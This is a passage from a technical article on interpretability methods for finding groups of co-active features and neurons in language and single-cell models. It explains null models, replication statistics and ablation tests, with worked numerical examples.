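$P(i)$ is the share of positions at which feature $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share at which both features are. A PMI of 0 means the features are active together as often as expected by chance, and each additional point doubles that frequency. An average feature in this study is active at 32/4,608, or about 0.7%, of positions. Two such features would be active together at about 196 of the four million positions by chance. If they were active together at 1,565 positions, eight times as many, their PMI would be 3.

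Like the z-score, PMI can be very high for rare features that are active together only once. Kendiukhov kept only links that passed a permutation test at $p < 0.001$. The first layer has about 10.6 million pairs of features, so roughly 10,600 would pass by chance, but 446,324 passed.

The Leiden algorithm divided each layer's graph into 6 to 12 modules, 141 in total. Because each layer has its own graph, a biological theme that persists through the network can count as a separate module in every layer. The same method found 76 modules in the 12 layers of scGPT, another single-cell model.

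The Geneformer modules average about 576 features each, and their names are based on annotations of those features. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest mean activation and used five databases to check whether they were unusually common in any known biological process or pathway. The six modules in the first layer have names such as "Cell Cycle / DNA Replication" and "Immune Signaling". However, between 41% and 55% of features in each layer had no significant match, and the paper describes no separate test of whether a name fits its module as a whole. Kendiukhov also notes that with so few modules covering at least 96% of the features, almost any two related features might end up in the same module.

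Kendiukhov tested the causal effects of individual features but not of modules, so we don't know whether the features in a module work together. The test in Geneformer set 50 well-annotated features in one layer to zero, one at a time, and compared the effect on genes that matched the feature's annotation with the effect on other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, so the typical feature had a larger effect on the genes that matched its annotation. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which shows no such difference, although that test replaced the real gene-activity values with a constant.

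Another test compared normal cells with cells in which experimenters had suppressed a single gene. For 92 of the 100 suppressed genes, some features responded. But only three of the 48 transcription factors among those genes, which control other genes, produced responses that matched their known targets. The features seem to reflect which genes are active together much more than which genes control others. Modules built by grouping features that activate together are likely to have the same limitation.

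The modules group features that are active on the same genes. Kendiukhov did not score the modules in each cell to see whether the cells fell into subtypes, although the Geneformer graphs come from one cell line and could in principle have revealed variation within a category. A later analysis compared 56 cell types, again using individual features. The study therefore gives a broad map of the models' biological knowledge but no evidence of subtypes.

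### Jaccard similarity and nested features

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b that make more sense as a group than alone. They measured the co-occurrence of each pair of features with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They raised the similarity required to connect two features until no group had more than 200 features.

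The choice of measure affects which features end up together. The table applies PMI and Jaccard similarity to the rare and common pairs from the earlier z-score example and to a new, nested pair, all in a million tokens:

| Pair | Tokens with each feature | Tokens with both | Expected by chance | PMI | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1,000 and 1,000 | 12 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.006 |
| Common | 100,000 and 100,000 | 10,200 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
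| Nested | 10,000 and 100 | 100 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.01 |

In the nested pair, the rarer feature is active only when the more common one is, as might happen with a feature for contracts and one for legal text. PMI gives this pair the highest score. Jaccard similarity gives it a low score because the features differ so much in frequency, and scores the common pair higher even though that pair barely exceeds chance. Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity partly to give less weight to pairs in which one feature is active whenever the other is. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a researcher looking for subtypes may want to keep those links.

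### Features whose meaning depends on others

One of the groups in GPT-2 Small contains eight features for days of the week. Seven respond to one day each. The eighth, number 8838, is active alongside the day's own feature when the day's name has no space in front of it, a form that GPT-2 represents with a separate token. Judged by the texts that activate it most, feature 8838 looks like a second Tuesday feature. It also connects the other seven, which would not otherwise form a group because only one of them is active at a time.

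The two forms of "Friday" show variation within a category because they share a label but activate different combinations of features. The difference is a minor one in spelling, though, and feature 8838 could probably distinguish the two forms by itself if a researcher had labels for them. Reading the feature on its own gave the wrong description, which is a different failure from a single-unit probe missing the distinction.

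One group of features in Gemma-2-2b responds to the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One feature is active in every case, and others indicate the kind of quantity. In "many of", the feature for "some of" activates more strongly than the one for "all of", and in "almost all of" it activates less strongly. The phrases therefore form a continuum, and an algorithm that divided them into two subtypes would have to draw an arbitrary line. Features in other groups distinguish uses of "how" or kinds of possessor, such as a named person or an object. Phrases that could be read in two ways, such as "how I train you", activate features for both readings.

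These examples are the closest evidence here for differences within a category, but Clarke and colleagues found them by looking through groups for ones that made sense, so the examples don't show how common such groups are. They also did not ablate the groups. Most of the features remained interpretable on their own, and co-occurrence became less common in SAEs with more features, so some of the structure may come from the dictionary rather than the model. In a sparser SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2b, a similar group separated the quantities more sharply.

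Groups can also miss members of a category. One group in Gemma-2-2b covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". When the researchers trained a linear probe to detect number words, the feature for "one" was the closest to the probe's direction. It was missing from the group because it rarely occurred with the others, possibly due to absorption. The months group in GPT-2 Small likewise has no feature for May, although the SAE has one.

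### Grouping prompts by their features

A researcher can also group the prompts first and then look for the features that distinguish each group. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, did this with 500 prompts in each of 20 languages. They represented each prompt by its first-layer SAE activations, which they reduced to fewer dimensions using principal components. By default, their method connects each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours and runs the Leiden algorithm on the resulting graph. The other graphs in this section have features as nodes instead of prompts.

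The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match the real languages by checking whether the two groupings agree on which pairs of prompts belong together. Random clusters score 0 on average, and a perfect match scores 1. The nearest-neighbour graph scored 0.315, against 0.130 for agglomerative clustering and 0.118 for k-means. This is probably because k-means tends to produce compact groups around an average, while a neighbour graph can capture groups of any shape. The agreement was still far from perfect, and because languages have different vocabularies, the features may only reflect which words the prompts contain.

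The advantage also depends on the data. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando varied the settings on a smaller set of 17 languages with 200 prompts each, the index never rose above 0.031. They attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. With the default settings, the method produced 271 clusters, and they suggest that finer clusters reflect distinctions within languages.

Normalised mutual information measures how much information two groupings share, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each of the 271 clusters contained prompts in only one language, the score would be at least 0.67, but the reported score was 0.167. Most of the clusters must therefore mix languages.

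Once it has groups, the method tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others. For the Romance languages, this produced 2,453 candidate features, and a language model judge kept 18. The resulting features distinguish a known category from others. Finding subtypes would require running the method on prompts in one language to see whether it separates, for example, dialects or levels of formality. The paper reports no such test.

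## Checking that modules are not products of chance or of the method

Clustering algorithms return groups from any data, including pure noise, and a high modularity score doesn't rule noise out. Imagine 100 units that each respond to texts about one part of the year. Each unit correlates only with the units just before and after it, so the graph is a plain ring with no groups in it. Suppose an algorithm cuts the ring into ten arcs of ten units. Each arc contains 9 of the 100 connections, and its members have a tenth of all connection ends, so the modularity is

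$$Q = 10\left[\frac{9}{100} - \left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^2\right] = 0.8$$

This is a high score for an arbitrary division. There are ten places to start cutting, and all of them score 0.8.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, define the modularity of a layer as the highest $Q$ that any grouping of its units can reach. The null model subtracted in $Q$ applies to one fixed grouping, so it doesn't account for a search through a huge number of groupings that keeps the best. To account for the search, a researcher has to repeat it on data that contain no modules. *Dynamic reconfiguration of human brain networks during learning* (2010) calls such tests imperative before anyone uses community detection on brain data.

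### Shuffling the activations

The basic null model shuffles each unit's values separately across the inputs in the category. This preserves the unit's average, its spread and the number of inputs on which it is active, but removes its relationship with other units. The researcher then reruns the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including any choice of power or resolution, and repeats both steps many times. If $b$ of $n$ shuffles give modules at least as tight as the real ones, the p-value is $(b+1)/(n+1)$. With 50 shuffles it cannot fall below about 0.02, which is too high if the researcher is testing dozens of modules.

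Like the correlations, the shuffling has to stay within the category, or any two units that respond to programming will beat the null model.

Shuffling each unit separately also removes differences between inputs, which can make the null model too easy to reject. Suppose half the texts are long, and every unit is active on 30% of the long texts and 10% of the short ones but is otherwise independent. Each unit is then active on 20% of texts overall, so two units will be active together on 4% of texts in the shuffled data, compared with 5% in the real data. With 10,000 texts, this difference, which is due only to length, gives every pair of units a z-score of 6.25.

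A stricter null model preserves the number of active units on each text as well. The researcher finds two units and two texts where one unit is active only on the first text and the other only on the second, then swaps which text each unit is active on. This keeps the totals for every unit and text the same, and it is repeated until the pattern is well mixed. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper on using network neuroscience in interpretability, says null models of transformer graphs should preserve the architecture, the density of connections, the number of connections at each node and the order of the layers. Otherwise, a module might beat the null model only because units in neighbouring layers resemble each other.

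The ring of seasonal units would pass any of these shuffling tests, because the correlations between neighbours are real. Passing such a test is evidence that units are related, but they may not form separate groups.

### Untrained networks and shuffled weights

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Texts that share words still produce similar activations in it, so its units can form modules too. If the trained network's modules resemble these, they probably come from the texts or the architecture rather than from training.

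In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) tested whether image classifiers were more clustered than expected by chance, using weights instead of activations. They treated neurons as nodes and absolute weights as connections, divided each network into 12 groups by spectral clustering, and measured the normalised cut, which is low when most connection weight stays inside the groups. They compared trained networks with untrained ones and with 50 copies with the weights shuffled within each layer. The shuffled copies are a stricter test because they keep each layer's trained weight values, and any uneven set of weights allows some clustering.

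Comparisons with untrained networks and with shuffled copies sometimes gave different results. Small networks trained with a penalty on large weights had lower cuts than untrained networks, but compared with their own shuffled copies, they did worse than networks trained without the penalty. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, improved the results in both comparisons. Medium-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were typically no more clusterable than their shuffled copies unless training combined dropout with pruning, the removal of small weights. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet were each more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

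An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), compared each network with 320 shuffled versions of itself. Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more modular than all 320, as were two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits and one of ten trained on CIFAR-10. The paper nevertheless called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A network can be more modular than every shuffled version by only a small margin, so the size of the difference matters as well as the p-value.

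Filan and colleagues also found that the score can mislead. Some networks had cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had become disconnected from the rest, while most of the network was no more modular than before. They retrained those networks. It helps to check the sizes of the modules behind any score.

### Split halves, seeds and the adjusted Rand index

A real module should reappear when the researcher repeats the analysis. The researcher can test this by randomly dividing the inputs into halves, finding modules in each half separately, and comparing them. All the texts from one document should go in the same half, or the halves will share its vocabulary. Algorithms such as Leiden also make random choices, so the researcher should repeat the analysis on the same data with new random seeds. The 2010 brain study ran community detection 100 times on each network because different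 runs gave different results.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI), which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used to compare clusters of prompts with languages, can also compare two groupings of units. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of pairs that share a group in both groupings, $a$ the number that share one in the first, $b$ the number that share one in the second, and $T$ the total number of pairs. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{n_{11} - ab/T}{\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - ab/T}$$

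The term $ab/T$ is the number of shared pairs expected by chance when the group sizes stay fixed, so unrelated groupings score 0 on average.

Take six units, with units 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4, 5 and 6 in another. On a second run, unit 3 moves, so the groups are 1 and 2, and 3 to 6. There are 15 pairs, of which 6 share a group in the first run, 7 in the second and 4 in both. Chance predicts $6 \times 7/15 = 2.8$, so

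$$\text{ARI} = \frac{4 - 2.8}{6.5 - 2.8} \approx 0.32$$

For ten of the 15 pairs, the two runs agree on whether the pair belongs together. Without the correction, the agreement would therefore look much better, at 0.67.

Rerunning the algorithm with new seeds can show that the ring's groups are arbitrary. The ARI between two runs is 0.78 if the second run moves every cut by one unit, and 0.39 if it moves them by five. However, an algorithm that always starts from the same node may cut the ring in the same place every time, so agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than agreement between halves.

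Units that belong to no module can inflate the adjusted Rand index (ARI). Suppose that, of 1,000 units, the same 900 are unassigned in both halves of the data. The other 100 form two modules of 50 in each half, but a unit's module in one half is unrelated to its module in the other. The ARI is 0.98 if the unassigned units count as a group, but about −0.01 among the 100 assigned units. Researchers should report the ARI for assigned units separately.

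Changing the resolution is a similar check. The twenty-unit example gave the same two modules for any density threshold between 0 and 0.2, as we would want from real groups. A module that appears at only one setting, and breaks up or merges at neighboring settings, may be a product of that setting. *A Path Already Walked* recommends also varying the threshold that turns correlations into connections, because each decision in building a graph can change the result.

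Different measures of similarity can produce different modules. Lange and colleagues clustered the hidden units of small, fully connected networks using several measures. Two of the "upstream" measures were whether units varied together across inputs and whether they responded to the same small changes in an input. Two of the "downstream" measures were whether units moved the network's outputs in the same direction and whether one unit's effect on the training loss depended on the other's activity. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar modules, but upstream and downstream modules had little in common. In a language model, a low adjusted Rand index (ARI) between activation-based and attribution-based modules might therefore mean that both sets are real but describe different things.

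### Preservation on new text sources

When texts from one website are split in half, both halves share the site's style and formatting, so a module that tracks a page template will appear in both. Testing on a different source is harder. The obvious method, finding modules again in the new texts and cross-tabulating them against the old ones, can make a module seem to vanish when the algorithm has only placed its boundaries slightly differently.

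Langfelder, Luo and colleagues (2011), in *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?*, developed statistics that measure whether a module's original members still form a module in new data, without clustering the new data. Density statistics measure how strongly the members correlate with each other. Connectivity statistics measure whether the pattern of correlations is the same, for example whether the same pairs are most strongly correlated and the same members are most central.

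Each statistic needs a baseline, so the researcher assigns units to modules at random in the new data, keeping the module sizes, and recalculates it many times. (Researchers also use shuffled modules as a baseline for causal tests.) The difference between the real value and the average random value, divided by the standard deviation of the random values, is a Z score. Langfelder and colleagues combine the scores as

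$$Z_{\text{summary}} = \frac{Z_{\text{density}} + Z_{\text{connectivity}}}{2}$$

A value above 10 counts as strong evidence of preservation, a value between 2 and 10 as weak to moderate evidence, and a value below 2 as no evidence.

The choice of method changed the result of their comparison of gene activity in the brains of men and women. Cross-tabulation showed no counterpart in women for three modules found in men, which could have led to a claim about sex differences. The preservation statistics gave moderate to strong evidence that all three were present in women too. A group of cholesterol genes shows why it is useful to measure connectivity separately from density. These genes were densely connected in mouse liver but not in fat tissue, yet the pattern of their connections was moderately preserved.

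Z scores grow with the size of the module. Suppose the new source has 100 texts, so that a correlation between unrelated units has a standard error of about 0.1. If ten units have an average correlation of 0.03, the density Z is about 2. For 100 units with the same average, it is about 21, because the average covers 4,950 pairs instead of 45. *Cross-species gene modules emerge from a systems biology approach to osteoarthritis* gives an example in its comparison of rats with humans. A group of 100 randomly chosen genes showed no preservation, as it should, but the genes that belonged to no module, which were most of the genes in the study, scored highly as a group.

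Langfelder and colleagues offer an alternative called medianRank, which ranks modules by the observed statistics instead of their Z scores and depends much less on module size. It can show which of several modules is best preserved, but a module can rank first even when all of them are poorly preserved.

The thresholds of 2 and 10 came from simulations of gene data and may not suit neurons, especially when thousands of texts make even weak correlations statistically significant. Including a few random modules of various sizes would be a sensible precaution.

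### Planted modules

These checks can rule out false modules, but they don't measure how often the method misses real ones. Measuring that requires data with a known module. The simplest way to make such data is to take real activations, pick ten unrelated units, and raise their values by one standard deviation on a random half of the category's inputs. The researcher then checks whether the analysis finds those ten units. Repeating this with smaller shifts and fewer units shows what the method can detect. If it recovers a planted module only one time in ten, its failure to find subtypes in the original data is very weak evidence that there are none.

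The test should include cases where there is nothing to find. Langfelder and colleagues simulated seven situations, in which some modules survived in the new data, some disappeared, and others kept their density but lost their internal pattern. They graded each statistic from 1 to 4 on how well it distinguished preserved modules from the others. $Z_{\text{summary}}$ averaged 3.4 and medianRank 3.7, compared with 2.6 for cross-tabulation. Cross-tabulation did well when the surviving modules were strong but got the lowest grade when they were weak, and we should expect subtypes to form weak modules. The grades slightly overstate how well $Z_{\text{summary}}$ performs, since its thresholds were also based on simulations.

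Filan and colleagues tried something similar with trained networks, using a task that seemed to require modules. They trained networks to add the classes of two small images placed side by side, so that some neurons could specialise in the left image and others in the right. In a control task, both images belonged to the same class and the network only had to name that class. Networks trained on the addition task were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, as expected, but their normalised cuts were not lower. A planted task is a less certain test than planted activations, because the network may solve it without forming modules.

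### What the checks have found in language models

*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 project, looked for modules in two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. It used cosine similarity to compare the models' internal states on four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. Texts of the same type tended to produce similar states in the later layers, although the states for the news articles were not very similar to each other. The project found no strong evidence for or against modularity.

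It could hardly have done so with ten texts and no null model, and it compared texts instead of grouping units. One of its more promising findings was that a single coordinate of the larger model's residual stream clearly separated the texts by type. But if we rank the ten texts at random, the three types form three unbroken blocks about once in 700 times. The model has more than 2,000 such coordinates, so a few of them should separate the types by chance.

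Deng and Jin used far more data in a more recent paper, *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*. They built co-activation networks for every layer of two Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Their units were 16,384 transcoder features per layer from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, an open set of interpretability tools, and they recorded the features' activity over a million tokens of educational web text. They report that both models match four properties of the brain's cortex at similar values: modular communities, highly connected hubs, short paths between tightly knit neighbourhoods, and a mismatch between structure and activity. The communities and hubs also had interpretable meanings.

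The resemblance to the cortex does not replace a null model, and the abstract doesn't mention one. Some of these properties arise easily. If one unit correlates at 0.8 with a second, and the second at 0.8 with a third, the first and third must correlate at 0.28 or more. Networks built from correlations therefore contain many triangles, whatever the units represent, and appear more clustered than a network with random connections. A fairer comparison would use networks built the same way from shuffled activations and from an untrained model.

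*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, between 27% and 52% of active features had such a match, depending on the transcoder and on whether the layers came from the first or second half of the model. Neurons and features with similar output directions do not always activate together. In a sample of such pairs from a larger Gemma 3 model, the neuron's activation predicted when the feature was active with a median AUC of 0.977, but the AUC was below 0.7 for 29% of the pairs. If many of the features that Deng and Jin used also match single neurons, a network of ordinary neurons might show much of the same organisation.

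An exploratory analysis of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 27B did use shuffled data and resampling. It built the graph with nodewise LASSO, which predicts each feature from the others while penalising the size of the weights:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_t \Big(x_{jt} - \sum_{k\ne j}\beta_{jk}x_{kt}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{k \ne j}|\beta_{jk}|$$

Here $x_{jt}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on sample $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Most weights become zero, and two features are connected only if each helps to predict the other. This tends to remove indirect links. If features 1 and 3 are correlated only because both follow feature 2, neither helps to predict the other once feature 2 is included.

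The analysis drew 30 samples of text and shuffled each feature's values once per sample for comparison. In the real data, 204,609 connections appeared in at least one sample, but shuffled data would have produced about 196,273, so nearly all of them could be noise. Of the 57,047 that appeared at least twice, chance would account for 1,981, or 3.5%. Only 302 connections, among 227 of the roughly 131,000 features, appeared in all 30 samples.

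Apart from pairs that were mostly duplicates, the most stable connections formed one large group and a few small modules for possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", "has been", and similar features. Common grammar appears in every sample, but a subtype found in one text in a thousand may not, so strict stability requirements can remove the very subtypes a researcher is looking for. All the samples came from the same dataset, so they don't show whether the modules would appear in data from other sources.

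### Testing many modules against many labels

Once modules have passed these checks, researchers usually test whether their scores are associated with known properties of the texts, such as genre, length or source. Testing 20 modules against 50 labels takes 1,000 tests, and about 50 of them will be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 even if no module is related to any label.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported associations that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that is no greater than $kq/m$, where $k$ is its position and $q$ the chosen rate. It accepts that result and all those before it. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, and $q$ is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Without correction,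 four would pass. *Co-Expression Networks Unveiled Long Non-Coding RNAs as Molecular Targets of Drugs* used the procedure to test which gene modules responded to treatments for bipolar disorder. The count $m$ should include every test the researcher ran, even those at resolutions they later abandoned.

Knockoffs are a newer method that handles correlated units differently. For each unit, the researcher creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other units but no information about the label beyond what the real units provide. A classifier then receives the real units and the copies together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight of unit $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its copy, the test statistic is

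$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A unit that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of strongly negative values is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. The method selects every unit with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

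Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At $q = 0.1$, it selected 129 of the 512 most active features in a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model. By the formula, at most 11 features can have scored as far below zero as the selection cutoff is above it.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The conclusion about the rest does not follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones. A feature may also go unselected because another feature carries the same information. He interprets strongly negative values as signs of misleading features, but some negative values are expected by chance, and the method depends on them. The 10% limit on false discoveries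 is also uncertain, because it assumes that the copies imitate the real features accurately. He generated the copies from a normal distribution, although sparse autoencoder features are zero on most inputs.

Module scores may suit this method better, because averages of many units are often closer to a normal distribution. But the 1 in the numerator means that at $q = 0.1$ the method selects either at least ten modules or none, so Benjamini–Hochberg is more practical when there are only a dozen or so modules. Neither method shows whether an association is due to a confound or whether the inputs themselves fall into subtypes.

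| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The modules come from chance correlations | Shuffled activations give modules that are just as tight |
| Some texts activate more units than others | The modules beat ordinary shuffling, but not shuffling that keeps each text's number of active units |
| The modules come from vocabulary or architecture | An untrained network has similar modules |
| There are too few inputs, or a few outliers dominate | Modules from two halves of the data have a low ARI |
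| The algorithm has divided a continuum | Boundaries move with the random seed or between halves |
| The modules depend on one setting | They break up or merge at nearby resolutions |
| Unassigned units inflate the agreement | The ARI falls sharply when only assigned units count |
| The modules are specific to one source | Density and connectivity are no better than for random groups in new texts |
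| A module scores well only because it is large | Its Z score is high, but its average correlation is tiny |
| The method misses real modules | It does not recover planted ones |
| A link with a label is one lucky result among many | It disappears after correction for all the tests |

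## Testing modules by removing and keeping their neurons

A module can outperform every null model, reappear in new texts and correlate with a label without influencing the model's output, so researchers also have to test its effect by ablating it. Shilov and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire ablated thousands of modules in Llama-3.1-8B. One of their examples may also show differences within a category.

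### From ten million prompts to candidate modules

About half of the ten million prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. The researchers also included about 470,000 prompts chosen for behaviours that seemed likely to depend on few neurons, such as writing code, answering quiz questions and using the grammar of other languages.

For each prompt, they scored neurons by activation times gradient at the final token and kept the top five in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons out of 430,080. They left out the last two layers, where predictions seemed to depend on more neurons. They then linked the selected neurons by their z-scores, grouped them with the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions, pooled the groups and kept those with up to 128 neurons.

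The score was checked against a set of neurons in layer 18 that another team had already linked to addition, including sums with hours, months and weekdays. On numerical sums, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons. On weekday questions, they included 14 of 15. Forty neurons picked at random from the layer's 14,336 would include about 0.08 of the 28 on average. The score can therefore find neurons that matter, at least for arithmetic.

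### Three tests and their thresholds

All three tests use KL divergence, the measure Deng and colleagues used to rank their components, to compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after an ablation. The divergence is zero only when the probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit. It weights each token by its original probability, so it rises most when an ablation makes a likely token much less likely.

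Shilov and colleagues count a prediction as disrupted if the divergence is at least 0.7 and as preserved if it is at most 0.2. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 90%, and the ablation scales the probabilities of all other words by the same factor. The divergence is 0.71 if the first word's probability falls to 33% and 0.20 if it falls to 62%, so even a "preserved" prediction can change noticeably. The divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions in the first case would give 0.94 instead of 0.71.

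Each test applies to a module and a set of layers that contain some of its neurons:

1. **Necessity.** Set the module's neurons in those layers to zero. The divergence must be at least 0.7.
2. **Sufficiency.** Set all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the "always on" neurons, which matter on a large share of prompts. The divergence must be at most 0.2.
3. **Layer necessity.** Set all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero, including the module's, but again keep the "always on" neurons. The divergence must be at least 0.7.

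The third test checks whether the second succeeded for a trivial reason. If a set of layers contributes almost nothing to a prediction, keeping any six of its neurons will preserve that prediction. The third test also shows that the "always on" neurons are not enough by themselves.

The researchers say a module explains a prompt if it passes all three tests on the same set of layers. They tried every consecutive run in the module's list of layers, so a module with neurons in six layers had 21 chances to pass. They tested a module only on prompts where at least one of its neurons ranked in the top five in its layer.

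A module with one vital neuron and twenty that do nothing would pass all of these tests as easily as the vital neuron alone, so the researchers also have to test parts of the module.

Studies of circuits use similar tests. Arora and colleagues measure the model's preference for the correct verb in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If $m(M)$ is the preference in the full model, $m(C)$ the preference with only the circuit left intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference with everything ablated, then

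$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Preferences of 4, 3.6 and 0 logits give a faithfulness of 0.9. A second score, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with only the circuit removed, and should be close to zero. These tests ablate everything outside the circuit, whereas a module only has to work without the other neurons in the layers tested.

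*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines a circuit's necessity as the difference between the accuracy after removing a random control set of the same size and the accuracy after removing the circuit, divided by the original accuracy. If a model scores 80% intact, 72% without the random set and 32% without the circuit, the necessity is (72 − 32) / 80 = 0.5.

### Six neurons for "an"

The module for "an" passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in the article "an". This shows the module's effect is specific, but it doesn't show how many prompts ending in "an" depend on it. To find out, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 such prompts, regardless of whether the module had passed the tests on them. They focused on the part of the module in layers 2 to 14, which has one neuron in each of six layers.

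| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all neurons except four "always on" ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four "always on" ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction was "essential", at 75%. Without the six neurons, the top prediction was "crucial", at 33%, a word that fits after "a" but not "an". Removing six random neurons from the same layers barely changed most predictions.

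The last row of the table is the more impressive result because the prediction held after all but ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers were removed. It is less clear why removing only the module did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in its layers. Some of the other neurons may favour words that begin with a consonant, in which case removing them too would cancel part of the damage.

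### Why removing one neuron can show nothing

The researchers then tested all 64 combinations of the module's six neurons on 100 prompts on which the module had passed. They kept the rest of those layers ablated, except for the four "always on" neurons. Each of the six neurons is in a different layer, so the layer number identifies it.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
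| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing these neurons one at a time would make each of them seem unimportant. Even the neuron in layer 14, which restores most of the prediction by itself, makes almost no difference when it is the only one removed. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" because the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

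This is a strong argument for testing groups, but it applies only to removal. Keeping one neuron at a time would have revealed the neuron in layer 14. The attribution score also evaluates neurons one at a time, and it was enough to find the members of this module. It ranks neurons within a layer, so a neuron can be in the top five even if removing it would barely change the output.

The pattern also does not prove that some neurons compensate for the loss of others. Consider an invented model that chooses only between "essential" and "crucial". Without the module, "essential" trails by 4 logits, and each of the six neurons adds 2 logits in its favour, whatever the others do:

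| Neurons removed | Lead of "essential" in logits | Probability of "essential" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 99.97% | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 5 | −2 | 12% | 2.1 |
| 6 | −4 | 2% | 4.0 |

Removing each neuron reduces the logit lead of "essential" by the same amount, but its probability starts so close to 100% that removing the first neuron barely changes the divergence. Each neuron's contribution would be obvious if measured in logits. The real module may work this way, or its neurons may compensate for each other, and the published divergences cannot distinguish between the two.

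Some evidence from other models favours simple addition. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering "Scar" requires first identifying the main character as Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt asking only for the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 model-question pairs. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

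Yavuz then measured the effects of all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the preferred answer. The sum of the neurons' separate effects on the logits predicted the effects of the subsets well ($R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90), although the real effects were about a fifth smaller than the sums. Very few pairs had a joint effect clearly different from the sum of their separate effects.

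In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the other 13. The difference would be explained if the neurons' effects add up, because a small lead then takes fewer neurons to overturn. But Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. The study also covered at most 11 questions per model, in models with no more than 1.7 billion parameters.

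A module passes the necessity test if removing its neurons changes the model's answer. Even then, other modules may serve the same function, and some of its neurons may not be needed.

### One neuron that the copying module needs

Another module that Shilov and colleagues studied copies names from earlier in the text. One prompt mentioned malware disguised as a file called "Delta.exe" and later reached a point where the file's name should appear again. The intact model predicted "Delta" with near certainty. After the researchers removed the module's seven neurons, the model's top prediction was "location", with 85% probability.

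Removing one of the seven neurons, in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Single-neuron ablation would have found this neuron easily. The other six cannot replace it, so modules are not always redundant. Attention heads that copy from context may be part of the same mechanism, but the researchers did not test this.

A list of a module's neurons does not show which of these two patterns the module follows. A module of six neurons has only 64 subsets, so testing them all takes little compute. A module of 42 neurons, the size of the multiplication module, has more than four trillion subsets, so a researcher would have to test only a sample.

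### How many prompts the modules explain

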